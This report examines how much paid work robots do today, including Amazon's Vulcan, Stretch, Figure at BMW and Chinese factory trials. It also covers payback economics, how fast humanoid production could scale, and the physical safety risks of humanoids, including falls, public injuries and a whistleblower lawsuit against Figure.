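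Many jobs need neither legs nor human-like hands, especially if the employer can change the work. Brooks describes how soft shipping packages and suction grippers developed together, until suction became the fastest and easiest way to pick up the packages. Binder expects more such changes. Today's production requires dexterity because people designed it for workers with hands, but a robot with a drill mounted on its arm doesn't need fingers to pull the trigger.

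Customers have so far often preferred simpler machines. While Atlas was being prepared for its first industrial deployments in early 2026, the logistics company DHL agreed to take more than 1,000 additional units of Stretch, Boston Dynamics' one-armed, wheeled warehouse robot. In a talk about factory work, Boston Dynamics argues that tasks vary so much that robots need general-purpose hands and behaviour, though it acknowledges that making these economical is still an open challenge. Both choices make sense because a specialised machine is justified when it would move thousands of boxes a day, but not when its job comes up for only ten minutes a week.

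A human-level robot is defined as a single machine that can do most physical jobs, which favors legs and capable hands. Binder's industrial economy could instead use a mixture of fixed arms, wheeled manipulators and self-driving excavators. In factories, engineers can bring the work to these machines. They are less suited to maintenance and repair, because a broken pump may be up a ladder and behind a pipe, with bolts positioned for a human hand. Homes are an intermediate case. Xiaomi's wheeled robots tidied unfamiliar rooms in most trials, but a home with stairs would need one for each floor.

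## Are AI-controlled robots doing paid work, and does it pay?

Sales figures are a poor guide to how much work robots do, because many buyers want a robot to study or train. *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (People's Daily, 2026) describes a centre in Cixi, in eastern China, that opened in May with 40 robots practising jobs from nine local industries. The centre expects just over 90 hours of useful training a day in total, or about two and a quarter hours per robot. In a pilot, a robot does a real job, but the customer is still evaluating it. The strongest evidence of value is a customer who keeps paying after the pilot, and most of that evidence comes from warehouses.

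### Amazon's arms

Amazon has over a million robots, but most of them only move goods around. Scott Dresser, a vice-president in its robotics business, said in an October interview covered by Huxiu's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026) that just a few thousand are arms that pick up products or packages. The wheeled robots Amazon acquired with the company Kiva in 2012 carry whole sets of shelves to a worker, who takes out the product, so the robots never have to grasp anything.

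Vulcan, an arm with force sensors, takes over part of that worker's job. It mainly handles the highest and lowest compartments, which people reach by climbing a ladder or crouching. One version puts products away and another takes them out.

*Stow* (2025), Amazon's paper on the first version of the robot, compares it with people working on the same floor. In March 2025 the robots put away 224 items an hour and the people put away 243. Observers also checked 100,000 attempts. The robot succeeded in 85.9% of them, and in another 9.3% it failed but kept hold of the product, which only lost time. It dropped something in 3.8% and damaged something in 0.24%. A person has to deal with those drops and damaged items, about ten times an hour when the robot is putting away 224 items an hour.

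Vulcan can work 20 hours a day and handle 75% of the million kinds of product at a warehouse in Spokane, Washington, according to Barchart. At the March rate, it would put away as many items in a day as 2.3 people on eight-hour shifts.

Taking products out is harder, because the right one may be behind several others. From January to March 2025, Amazon's software sent Vulcan 6,561 requests it had classified as suitable for a robot, and Vulcan completed 4,690 (71.5%). It succeeded 90.9% of the time when it reached for the product, but it abandoned about a fifth of the requests before reaching, for example because it could not find a safe spot for its suction cup. A wheeled robot then has to carry the shelves to a person, which can add to congestion, according to Huxiu.

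These results are well below the 99% reliability that Rivière and Denain gave for warehouse picking based on interviews with roboticists. Vulcan may have improved since early 2025, but Amazon's figures deserve more weight because they come from counted attempts, and because a company that makes and uses a robot has little reason to exaggerate its failures.

Vulcan also seems to be spreading more slowly than Amazon planned. Hogg (2025) reported that Amazon would introduce it at more American and German sites in 2026, but Dresser now expects wider use in 2027. However, Amazon expects to more than double its total number of arms this year. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented a set of coordinated arms called Blue Jay, but according to a note added four months later, Amazon no longer uses it.

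Small improvements to Robin, an older arm that lifts packages off a conveyor belt, can prevent many failures because it handles so many packages. Choosing grasps with a learned model raised its success rate from 92.28% to 93.73%, in a comparison with about 1.16 million attempts with each method. Robin had handled over two billion packages by 2023, and an improvement of that size would prevent about 29 million failures across that many packages. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) tested a further refinement on two million picks at similar workstations. The refinement cut missed picks by 19%, from about 2.2% to 1.8%.

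None of this requires a VLA. The stowing version of Vulcan uses neural networks to interpret camera images, but engineers wrote its movements. A learned model that predicts which attempts will succeed made the robot about 7% faster. This design is close to the mix of learning and conventional engineering that Goldberg recommends.

### Boxes and towels

Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers at warehouses, including Gap's. Rivière and Denain estimate its price at $300,000 to $500,000 and write that it appears to work faster than people, though an employee has to bring it to the right place. The best evidence that Stretch pays is that DHL, which already uses it and knows what it costs to run, agreed to take more than 1,000 additional units.

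DYNA Robotics has the clearest commercial record of robots handling cloth. At Monster Laundry, its robot folded over 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, and 99% met the quality standard. A person might have to refold about 22 of the roughly 2,200 towels it folded each day.

In a separate test, DYNA's robot folded over 850 napkins in 24 hours without human intervention, at roughly 60% of human speed. The 60% figure is doubtful because the robot took about 100 seconds per napkin, so a person would need a full minute, which is plausible only for an elaborate fold. The lack of interventions is more impressive because nobody had to stand beside the robot.

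Agility Robotics' Digit has done some of the most clearly commercial work of any humanoid robot. It moved over 100,000 plastic crates for the logistics company GXO, which pays for the robots as a service, according to New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)* (2026). The tracker is a market-research blog, so the figure needs better support.

### Humanoids at BMW

In 2025 Figure's robots loaded sheet-metal parts into a welding fixture at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that they loaded over 90,000 parts in over 1,250 hours, working ten-hour shifts on weekdays. The robots were supposed to load three parts in each 84-second cycle, load the parts correctly in more than 99% of cycles and need no interventions. Assembly Magazine's *Humanoid Robots Complete Trial Project at BMW Assembly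 Plant* (2025) notes that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these goals.

Figure's total of 90,000 parts works out to 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds. The robots weren't necessarily too slow, since they may have spent much of that time waiting for the production line. Even if every robot hour had replaced an hour of work by someone paid $30 an hour, the whole project would have saved $37,500 in wages. Rivière and Denain put the price of a single Figure robot at $130,000.

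BMW Group (2026) calls the project a pilot and gives no speeds or intervention counts either, but concludes that humanoids can do precise, repeatable work safely in real production. The plant has started testing the newer Figure 03 on another job, sorting parts from large containers into trolleys. In August 2026, BMW's Ulrich Wieland, who runs logistics there, said the robots are "still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*. BMW Group also describes its humanoid project in Leipzig as a pilot.

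### Chinese factories

Agibot, a Shanghai company that makes humanoids, ran eight robots day and night on a tablet production line at Longcheer Technology from 23 to 28 June 2026. They loaded, unloaded and moved materials with accuracy to within a millimetre, according to China Daily's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). An Agibot executive called this real production, but the article describes it as "prototype validation", and the run totalled at most 1,152 robot-hours. The first workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks.

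The garment makers Sunrise, Eifini and Chenfeng are running production trials of Aitu's robots, which separate pieces of fabric, a difficult material for robots to handle, and position them for sewing. Aitu reports a 97% success rate in separating pieces, but only for one product category and one type of fabric. It estimates that a robot would pay for itself in about 18 months. Its general manager says the robots can't yet run a whole production process without people.

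Another Chinese robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer, according to its maker. If the tasks were independent, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate under those conditions was below about 0.13%. The G2 also took over cutting screw threads in seat-belt parts. At its fastest, it took 12.9 seconds per part, compared with about 18 for a worker, and so produced about 40% more parts an hour.

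The battery maker CATL reports 99% reliability and human speed for humanoids that plug connectors into battery packs. If confirmed, this would be the most impressive of the factory results, because the connectors hang from flexible cables that twist and sag. CATL uses these robots itself, so their mistakes affect its own production.

### The payback calculation

Binder's six-week payback is the simplest case of a more general formula. The payback time in days is

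*P* / [*h* × (*ws* − *w*/*n* − *m*)]

Here *P* is the price, *h* the hours worked per day, *w* the hourly wage (again $30), *s* the robot's speed as a fraction of the worker's, *n* the number of robots one person watches and *m* the hourly cost of maintenance. The person watching earns the same wage.

| Assumptions for a $30,000 robot | Net value per hour | Payback time |
|---|---|---|
| Human speed, 24 hours a day, no supervision | $30.00 | 42 days |
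| A quarter of human speed, 20 hours a day | $7.50 | 200 days |
| The same, with one person watching every five robots | $1.50 | 1,000 days |
| The same, with a $5,000 hand that lasts 10,000 hours | $1.00 | 1,500 days |
| The same, but the hand lasts only 1,000 hours | −$3.50 | Never |

If maintenance costs are ignored, the robot makes money only if *s* is greater than 1/*n*. At a quarter of human speed, one person must watch more than four robots. Close to that limit, small improvements greatly shorten the payback time. If the person could watch ten robots instead of five, it would fall from 1,000 days to 333.

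If programming and integration make up 50 to 70% of the total cost of deploying a robot, as IFR's general secretary says, a $30,000 robot costs $60,000 to $100,000 to put to work, and every payback time at least doubles. Agibot's experience suggests that most of the added cost falls on the first workstation, which favours large customers with many identical workstations.

Published figures cover only some of the formula's inputs.

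| Robot and job | Time run | Speed against a worker | Human help | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan, putting products away | About 2,200 hours, for 500,000 items | 92% | About 10 times an hour | Amazon, as maker and user |
| Stretch, unloading boxes | Not given | Appears faster | Someone brings it into place | Rivière and Denain |
| DYNA, folding napkins | 24 hours | About 60% | None | DYNA |
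| Figure 02, loading metal parts | Over 1,250 hours | Not given | Not given | Figure |
| Agibot, moving tablet materials | Up to 1,152 hours | Not given | Not given | Agibot |
| G2, threading seat-belt parts | Not given | Up to 140% | Not given | People's Daily |

A fixed machine can realistically work 20 hours a day, but Figure's robots at BMW worked only 50 hours a week. Rivière and Denain find that robots are typically three to ten times slower than people, so a quarter of human speed is a reasonable estimate for robots in general, though the robots with the best commercial records are much faster.

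Supervision can decide whether a robot makes any money, but the evidence on it is the thinnest. In *1,000 humanoid robots. 1 factory* (Koetsier, 2026), Arnaud Robert, the president of Hexagon Robotics, says his company cares most about cycle time and human intervention. The accounts of Spartanburg give neither result. As a rough estimate for Vulcan, if each of its ten hourly mishaps takes a minute to clear up, one person could look after five or six robots. With one person for every five, each Vulcan would earn about $22 an hour after the cost of supervision. Even at a price of $300,000, it would then pay for itself in under two years.

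A low price can't make up for a robot's poor work. These prices are from Rivière and Denain, and the payback times assume that a robot works 20 hours a day and has no costs beyond its price.

| Robot | Price | At human speed | At a quarter of human speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | 23 days | 90 days |
| 1X Neo | $20,000, or $500 a month | 33 days | 133 days |
| Galaxea R1 Lite | $40,000 | 67 days | 267 days |
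| Figure 03 | $130,000 | 217 days | 867 days |
| Stretch (estimated price) | $300,000–500,000 | 500–833 days | Not applicable |

The G1 is cheap, but when a company had one water plants, it spilled water on the floor and poured some onto the leaves. Stretch costs at least 22 times as much, but it has repeat customers. Speed matters less in homes, because a robot can work while its owner is out. Rivière and Denain expect a large market for a robot that folds laundry and cleans with over 90% reliability, even if it costs around $20,000.

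### Why controlled surroundings matter

Robots are worth their cost today mainly for simple handling jobs that come up thousands of times a day in places where the owner controls the layout, partly because engineers can redesign the job. A person putting a product into a crowded shelf compartment at Amazon uses one hand to make room and the other to insert it. Amazon's Vulcan robot has one device to hold back the elastic bands across the compartment, a thin metal plank to push other products aside and small conveyor belts in its gripper to slide the new one in. People are still better at rearranging the contents, but the robot nearly matches their overall speed because it can do some of the steps at the same time.

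Vulcan can also avoid difficult cases. Its software searches up to 32 waiting products and 52 compartments for a combination that is likely to work, and a product that doesn't fit goes back in the queue. A household robot can't switch to an easier object when it has to pick up the only glass on the table. Factory robots can face difficult cases too. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), a VLA packed bags from a random pile into boxes. It sometimes grabbed several bags at once or left one sticking out of the box, and its attempts to recover sometimes failed.

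Loki Robotics has run cleaning robots in less controlled places, working eight-hour shifts on campuses and in offices for over six months. People had to operate the robots remotely in many unusual situations, and a robot took about ten times as long as a person to take out rubbish. At that speed, a robot does $3 worth of work an hour, so one person would have to oversee more than ten robots to make a profit.

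But predictable surroundings also suit cheaper machines. Ben Armstrong of MIT, quoted by Carscoops, says a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". His objection applies to jobs such as threading identical seat-belt parts, which a conventional arm could probably do, but less to work that keeps changing. Staples Canada, for example, replaced the conveyors in its largest fulfilment centre with robots.

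Robert accepts that a humanoid must do several jobs to be worthwhile. Hexagon's plan with the parts maker Schaeffler, which could eventually involve 1,000 robots, depends on moving them between tasks as demand shifts around the factory. Preparing the robots for each new task would have to take far less than the four months Agibot spent on its first workstation, or they would spend more time in preparation than at work.

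## How soon and how fast could capable robots spread?

Before robots can take over most physical work, developers must build one that is capable enough, and factories must then make it in very large numbers. Brooks writes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment and so make badly wrong predictions. A laboratory may improve its robots' control software every few months, but nobody can build a gear factory that quickly.

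The most detailed study of the second wait is by Denain and Rivière (April 2026). They assume that robots suddenly become able to do most manual tasks, making demand nearly unlimited, and estimate how fast production could grow with ordinary people running the factories.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
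| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If the number of humanoids kept doubling every six months, the world would have about 75 million of them by 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this trend because going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers wanted humanoids for research or marketing, so past sales don't show how demand for useful robots would grow. They trust the trend for four-legged robots more, because customers use those for inspection and security.

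The humanoid trend has barely slowed since. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, counted over 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) puts the firm's third-quarter count at over 16,000, for a total of more than 38,000. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the 2026 total will be about 54,000, or 3.4 times the 2025 figure. That is a doubling time of just under seven months.

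Other firms' counts for the first half of the year range from about 19,100 (TechNode, 2026) to nearly 25,000. The higher figure is from the research firm IDC, as reported in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The firms may define "humanoid" differently, since some of these robots have wheels.

Few of the new robots do physical work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and data collection. Another 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing, about 4,000 robots in total. DIGITIMES reports that the third quarter's growth came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues. The doubts about the six-month trend therefore still apply.

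### Wartime production

Denain and Rivière looked for a better guide in cases where a sudden need forced manufacturers to expand. The last column shows the growth after each shock divided by the growth before it.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
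| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |

They take 1.4 to 2.2 as the range for the most comparable cases, excluding rubber and drones. They then suppose that the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories are making about 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months, or growing 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying that by 1.4 to 2.2 gives 3.5- to 5.5-fold annual growth, which would raise output to roughly 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

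The starting point looks realistic. The annualized rate for the third quarter of 2026 is 64,000 humanoids, and doubling every nine months would bring it to about 230,000 by the end of 2027. The speed-up is harder to judge. Robots that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to investors than tanks were, but wartime governments could order whole industries to switch products.

### Factories and gears

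Having to build a new factory delays the first extra robots by at least several months. Tesla's Shanghai plant made its first trial cars eight months after construction began, and Denain and Rivière estimate that an urgent project in China would take six to nine months. Elsewhere, a new factory usually takes two years or more, although American carmakers can refit an existing plant in six to ten months.

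The number of factories is less of a problem. Agility Robotics' plant in the United States aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year in 70,000 square feet. Denain and Rivière assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year, which is close to the figure for cars. At that rate, making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 to 120,000 people to run them.

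Robot-making capacity is already growing. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a 14,000-square-metre plant that China's UBTECH opened in Liuzhou on 12 September. The plant should make over 10,000 legged and wheeled robots a year, at a rate of one every ten minutes. At that rate, one eight-hour shift on 250 days a year would produce 12,000 robots, and a line that never stopped would produce over 50,000. But so far the evidence for the ten-minute rate comes from a simulation and the plant's very recent start-up.

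UBTECH may also struggle to sell that many, as its capacity is currently growing faster than its deliveries. It delivered only about 1,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research, though it has raised its full-year target for its main industrial model to 5,000.

Parts are a tighter limit than buildings. The world makes more than enough cameras, batteries and bearings. The exception is reducers, the precision gear sets in a robot's joints. The humanoid design that Denain and Rivière use has three types:

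| Reducer | World output per year | Number per humanoid | Most humanoids per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that bear weight | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

These limits assume that robot makers could buy every reducer in the world, so the real limits are lower. They could fall further if other makers follow Tesla's Optimus, which has about 50 actuators in each hand, because each robot could then need three times as many reducers. If robots needed three times as many of every type, the limit would fall to under 170,000 robots.

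But reducer makers can expand, because reducers need tolerances of micrometres rather than the nanometres of computer chips, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030 without a shock, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold with one. The supply of other parts would then matter too. Current supplies of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders would each be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, though those estimates are probably too low because public data is poor.

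Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible, given the limits on both factories and gear supply. Making more than 15 million would take unusual luck and probably simple hands. Four-legged robots need fewer small gears, so their production could reach 8 to 15 million a year. These estimates are more useful than the wartime comparison alone because they show what manufacturers would have to expand.

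Without a sudden leap in capability, analysts expect far fewer robots. In April, IDC (2026) forecast over 510,000 humanoids for 2030, and in September it raised that to over 750,000. Morgan Stanley forecasts 446,000 for China alone, excluding robots that companies make for their own use, according to the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026). Bank of America expects 1.2 million worldwide, according to Fortune (2026). A fourfold rise in gear output would be enough to meet any of these forecasts.

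### Could factories make a billion robots a year?

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Benjamin Todd reaches a far higher estimate of a billion robots a year. Todd co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours but wrote the estimate in a personal capacity. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, each weighing roughly 1,500 kilograms. If they switched to 80-kilogram robots and produced half the total weight, they could make about 850 million a year, which Todd rounds to a billion. He thinks the switch could take under five years, as carmakers' switch to planes and tanks did in the Second World War, but allows that it could take much longer.

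Demand on that scale requires a low price. Todd starts from $100,000 per robot at 10,000 robots a year and assumes the cost falls by 20% each time production doubles, as it did for solar panels. Ten doublings would raise output about a thousandfold and cut the cost to about $11,000. A humanoid contains about a tenth as much material as a car, so Todd thinks the cost could eventually fall to around $2,000, even after doubling his estimate to allow for parts that are hard to make.

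The rate of decline is uncertain, since the rates Todd cites from other industries range from 5 to 40% per doubling. Bank of America expects the cost of a Chinese humanoid's parts to fall from $35,000 in 2025 to under $17,000 in 2030. Given its shipment forecast, that is a decline of only about 11% per doubling. But ten doublings at that rate, starting from $35,000, would also bring the cost to about $11,000. So Todd's price is plausible even if his learning rate is too high, because Chinese makers have started from a much lower cost.

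His production figure is harder to accept, because weight is a poor measure of a robot factory's capacity. An 80-kilogram robot has far more precision joints than 80 kilograms of car. Based on floor space and Denain and Rivière's densities, the world's car factories could assemble about 80 million robots a year. Running lines like UBTECH's day and night might bring that to 300 million. Gears are a bigger obstacle. A billion humanoids would need six billion planetary reducers, 2,000 times current output. Even if output grew 30-fold every three years, the fastest rate Denain and Rivière consider plausible, reaching that level would take almost seven years.

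Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, guessed in reply to Todd that a wartime effort without superintelligent AI could also reach a billion robots a year in about five years. With superintelligent AI in charge and governments waiving their rules, he expected it to take about one year. Going from 10,000 to a billion in five years means growing tenfold every year. Todd replied that even wartime industry didn't grow that fast for that long, and the table of wartime cases supports this. Synthetic rubber grew fastest in the table, at 4.65-fold a year, and at that rate it would take more than six years to get from today's 64,000 robots a year to a billion.

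Lee is much more cautious. In his debate with Cotra in the magazine Asterisk (Cotra and Lee), he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots that are easy to repair.

| Estimate | Humanoids | Time needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denain and Rivière | 5–10 million a year | 3 years | People run the factories, and gear output grows at least tenfold |
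| Todd, with car factories | 1 billion a year | Under 5 years | Carmakers can switch, at half efficiency by weight |
| Todd, without them | 1 billion a year | 17 years | Output doubles every year |
| Kokotajlo, wartime effort | 1 billion a year | About 5 years | Output grows tenfold every year |
| Kokotajlo, superintelligent AI | 1 billion a year | About 1 year | AI directs every step |
| Lee | 100 million to 1 billion in use | 10–20 years | The prototype must first become cheap and durable |

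Lee's estimate is closer to Denain and Rivière's than it looks. Suppose factories make 7 million humanoids a year at the end of 2030 and then double their output every one to two years. They would finish the hundred-millionth robot six to eight years after the demand shock and the billionth after 10 to 14. Most of the remaining difference arises because Denain and Rivière start with a robot ready for mass production, whereas Lee starts with a prototype that might cost a million dollars and need repairs after a few days. He argues that learning curves make the fall in manufacturing costs fairly predictable, but that nobody can say how long it will take to stop an elbow motor from wearing out after a week.

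Lee also says a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he is wrong. Shipments have since more than tripled in a year. This is only weak evidence against him, because so few of the robots went to factories and warehouses. A better test would be a similar rise in the number of robots that customers keep at work for years.

### Robots that build robots

Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help to make more robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI, with robots building factories around the clock, could make expansion 2 to 10 times faster than any in the past. Robots already do part of the work in Liuzhou, where UBTECH's wheeled robots unload pallets, refill parts bins and carry parts between stations, while automated machines tighten more than 2,000 fasteners. This is ordinary factory automation and doesn't yet show that humanoids can build one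 another.

Replacing assembly workers with robots would do little to speed up production in the first few years. If 120,000 people can make 10 million humanoids a year, companies can probably hire enough of them. At a billion a year, assembly alone would need up to 12 million people at the same ratio, and robot labour would matter much more. Before then, robots would help most by speeding up construction and expanding the supply of gears.

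Robot production could grow much faster than the fully automated economy in Binder's model, which doubles every two to three years, because one industry can take steel, electricity and workers from all the others. That advantage disappears once robots become a large part of the economy.

### When will robots be capable enough?

People who predict when capable robots will arrive have different interests. In September 2025, Brooks wrote that investors had told him everyone knew humanoids would take over most human jobs within two years. He called the idea that humanoids would replace manual workers within decades "pure fantasy thinking". In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade*, he predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". In 2025, Goldberg, whose company sells package-handling machines, also ruled out humanoid butlers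 and surgeons for at least ten years.

Forecasters on the website Metaculus, who compete to be accurate, expect faster progress. Metaculus released a set of questions alongside Denain and Rivière's study. In December 2026, forecasters estimated that general-purpose robots would be able to build a small house on their own in August 2032. They also gave an 80% chance that an organisation or state would launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031. The estimate for Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer* is August 2030. But only 16 people had forecast the house date and 19 the computer date, so a few more forecasts could easily shift both.

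In older forecasts, the expected date varies with the task. Metaculus' *When will a general purpose robotic manipulator be available* (2022) also lists forecasts of April 2032 for a reliable, general household robot (range 2029 to 2037) and 2041 for a robot on general sale that can safely change a baby's nappy (range 2033 to 2061).

Brooks and the Metaculus forecasters could both be right about a robot assembling a computer, because simple grippers might be enough. They disagree more clearly about household robots, because one that was truly reliable and general in 2032 would need more dexterity than Brooks expects by 2036.

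### Forecasts that have come due

Company targets for useful robots have mostly been too optimistic. In 2024, Elon Musk aimed to have a thousand or more Optimus robots working in Tesla's factories in 2025 and to sell them to other companies from 2026, according to comments on Metaculus (2024). Tesla shipped a few hundred humanoids at most in 2025, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in Fortune (2026). It was not among the five largest suppliers in the first half of 2026, the smallest of which shipped 650. Shipment counts may leave out robots that Tesla kept for itself, but they give no evidence that it met the 2025 target.

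Market analysts' forecasts have been both too low and too high. ABI Research's *Humanoid Robot Market Value* forecast 1,000 shipments for 2025, less than a tenth of the actual number. Liao (2026) reported in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* that Morgan Stanley had raised its 2026 forecast for China from 28,000 to 50,000. Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for 2026 looks far too high, because makers would have to ship about 52,000 in the last quarter, more than three times as many as in the third.

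The analysts have been less accurate about what the robots would do. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* predicted that total installations would pass 100,000 by 2027, and that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would take 72% of that year's robots. The total is on course, but manufacturing and warehousing took only 18% of robots in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple within about a year to match the forecast.

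Brooks's own record is better, though he scores it himself. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* reviews forecasts he made over eight years earlier. He had said that robots able to help elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, would not arrive before 2028. He said the same of robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door. In August 2026 he marked both predictions correct early, because he had seen no convincing demonstration of either. A "no earlier than" forecast fails only if progress is faster than expected, so his record shows that he was right to doubt the optimists, but not that his later dates are accurate.

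One of his forecasts is already harder to judge. He had predicted that before 2026 no laboratory would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home, and in August he wrote that none had. The next month, Figure announced its trial in 30 rented homes. The trial tested chores, not stairs and narrow passages, so it doesn't show whether his forecast was wrong, but it answers his complaint that the homes in humanoid videos are film sets.

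Self-driving cars are Brooks's best example of a slow technology. In 1987 he first heard a talk about one driving on a motorway near Munich, and he writes that in 2026 Waymo had a licence for only about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco. Carmakers could have supplied millions of vehicles at any time in those 39 years. Most of the delay came from making the cars reliable enough, which suggests that for robots, too, it is harder to predict when they will be capable enough than how long they will take to manufacture.

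Companies are expanding factories before robots are fully capable, so the wait for capable robots can overlap with the wait for mass production. If the breakthrough came in 2032 instead of 2027, and IDC's forecast of 750,000 humanoids for 2030 proved right, production would start from nearly four times the level in Denain and Rivière's scenario. At the growth rates they expect after a shock, that would save only about a year, so a five-year delay in capability would still postpone mass use by about four years.

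## How can a robot run by a learned policy be shown to be safe?

Before capable robots can spread widely, people must be able to work and live near them. A humanoid that weighs 60 kilograms, with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the floor, releases about 530 joules if it falls flat (60 × 9.81 × 0.9), as much as a 10-kilogram weight dropped from 5.4 metres. Cutting the power makes most machines safer. An industrial arm, for example, locks its brakes and stays in place. But a balancing robot falls over, so an ordinary emergency stop can cause an injury instead of preventing one.

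### Falls and blows

The limbs of a falling humanoid are also a hazard. When the robot starts to lose its balance, its motors drive the legs hard to recover. Brooks explains that the legs push the extra energy into the ground within a few hundred milliseconds if the recovery works, but swing freely at high speed and hit whatever is in the way if it fails. When a reader suggested cutting the power as soon as the robot detects a fall, Brooks answered that the limbs would keep moving anyway, "like an axe falling on you", so the robot has to avoid falling.

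People who have stood beside a child-sized humanoid may underestimate the danger of a larger one. Doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by 2³, or eight, so Brooks calculates that its motors need to supply eight times as much energy to keep it upright. A fall releases 16 times as much energy, because the centre of mass also starts twice as high. Real robots don't follow this scaling exactly, since designers can save weight. Small robots can also be dangerous. Unitree's G1 weighs about 35 kilograms, and if its centre of mass is 0.7 metres up, a fall releases about 240 joules. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-size robot that is walking.

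In the best-known injury so far, a G1 was performing programmed martial arts moves at an amusement park in Xinjiang when a kindergarten boy leaned in close and a spinning kick hit him in the abdomen. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026) reports that he was not seriously hurt. *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) reports that engineers said the robot was functioning "as intended". That may well be true, since the robot carried out its routine correctly, but nothing stopped the routine when a child came within reach, and no barrier kept the child away.

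Lim lists two earlier cases. In one, a G1 injured a child with its arm during a dance at a festival in March. In the other, a robot left its track at a sports event and ran into a spectator. *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Chinese robot that hit a wall in August while training for a competition, fell on its back and threw out sparks. These cases reached the public through news reports and videos, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

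The most serious allegations concern Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He claims that Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct safety complaints. According to Newsio's *Figure AI sued by whistleblower* (2025), he had warned executives that the robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull" and told them that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Futurism adds that the blow narrowly missed an employee. According to Robotics & Automation News (2025), he also claims that Figure's own impact tests measured more than twice the force needed to break an adult skull.

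The complaint also alleges that in the month Figure closed the funding round, it "gutted" a safety plan it had shown to investors. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports Gruendel's claim that the company rejected several of his proposals because it wanted to bring a robot to market quickly. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance and will discredit the allegations in court, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Gruendel says the company originally cited a change in business direction. No court had tried the claims by early December 2026.

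The allegation about the safety plan matters more than the impact measurements, because it concerns whether Figure had a reliable way to keep the robot's force away from people. Even if the measurements are accurate, they don't show a defect by themselves. Ordinary industrial arms can also kill a person, which is why factories fence them in.

### Fences, distance and limits on force

A fence around the robot arm is the simplest protection. A switch stops the arm when someone opens the gate, so the factory can run the arm at full speed the rest of the time.

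A robot without a fence can use sensors to keep a safe distance from people. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest person, and the robot must stop before they can touch. The minimum distance is therefore the distance the person can walk before the robot has stopped, plus the distance the robot travels in that time, plus a margin for measurement errors. Safety standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second.

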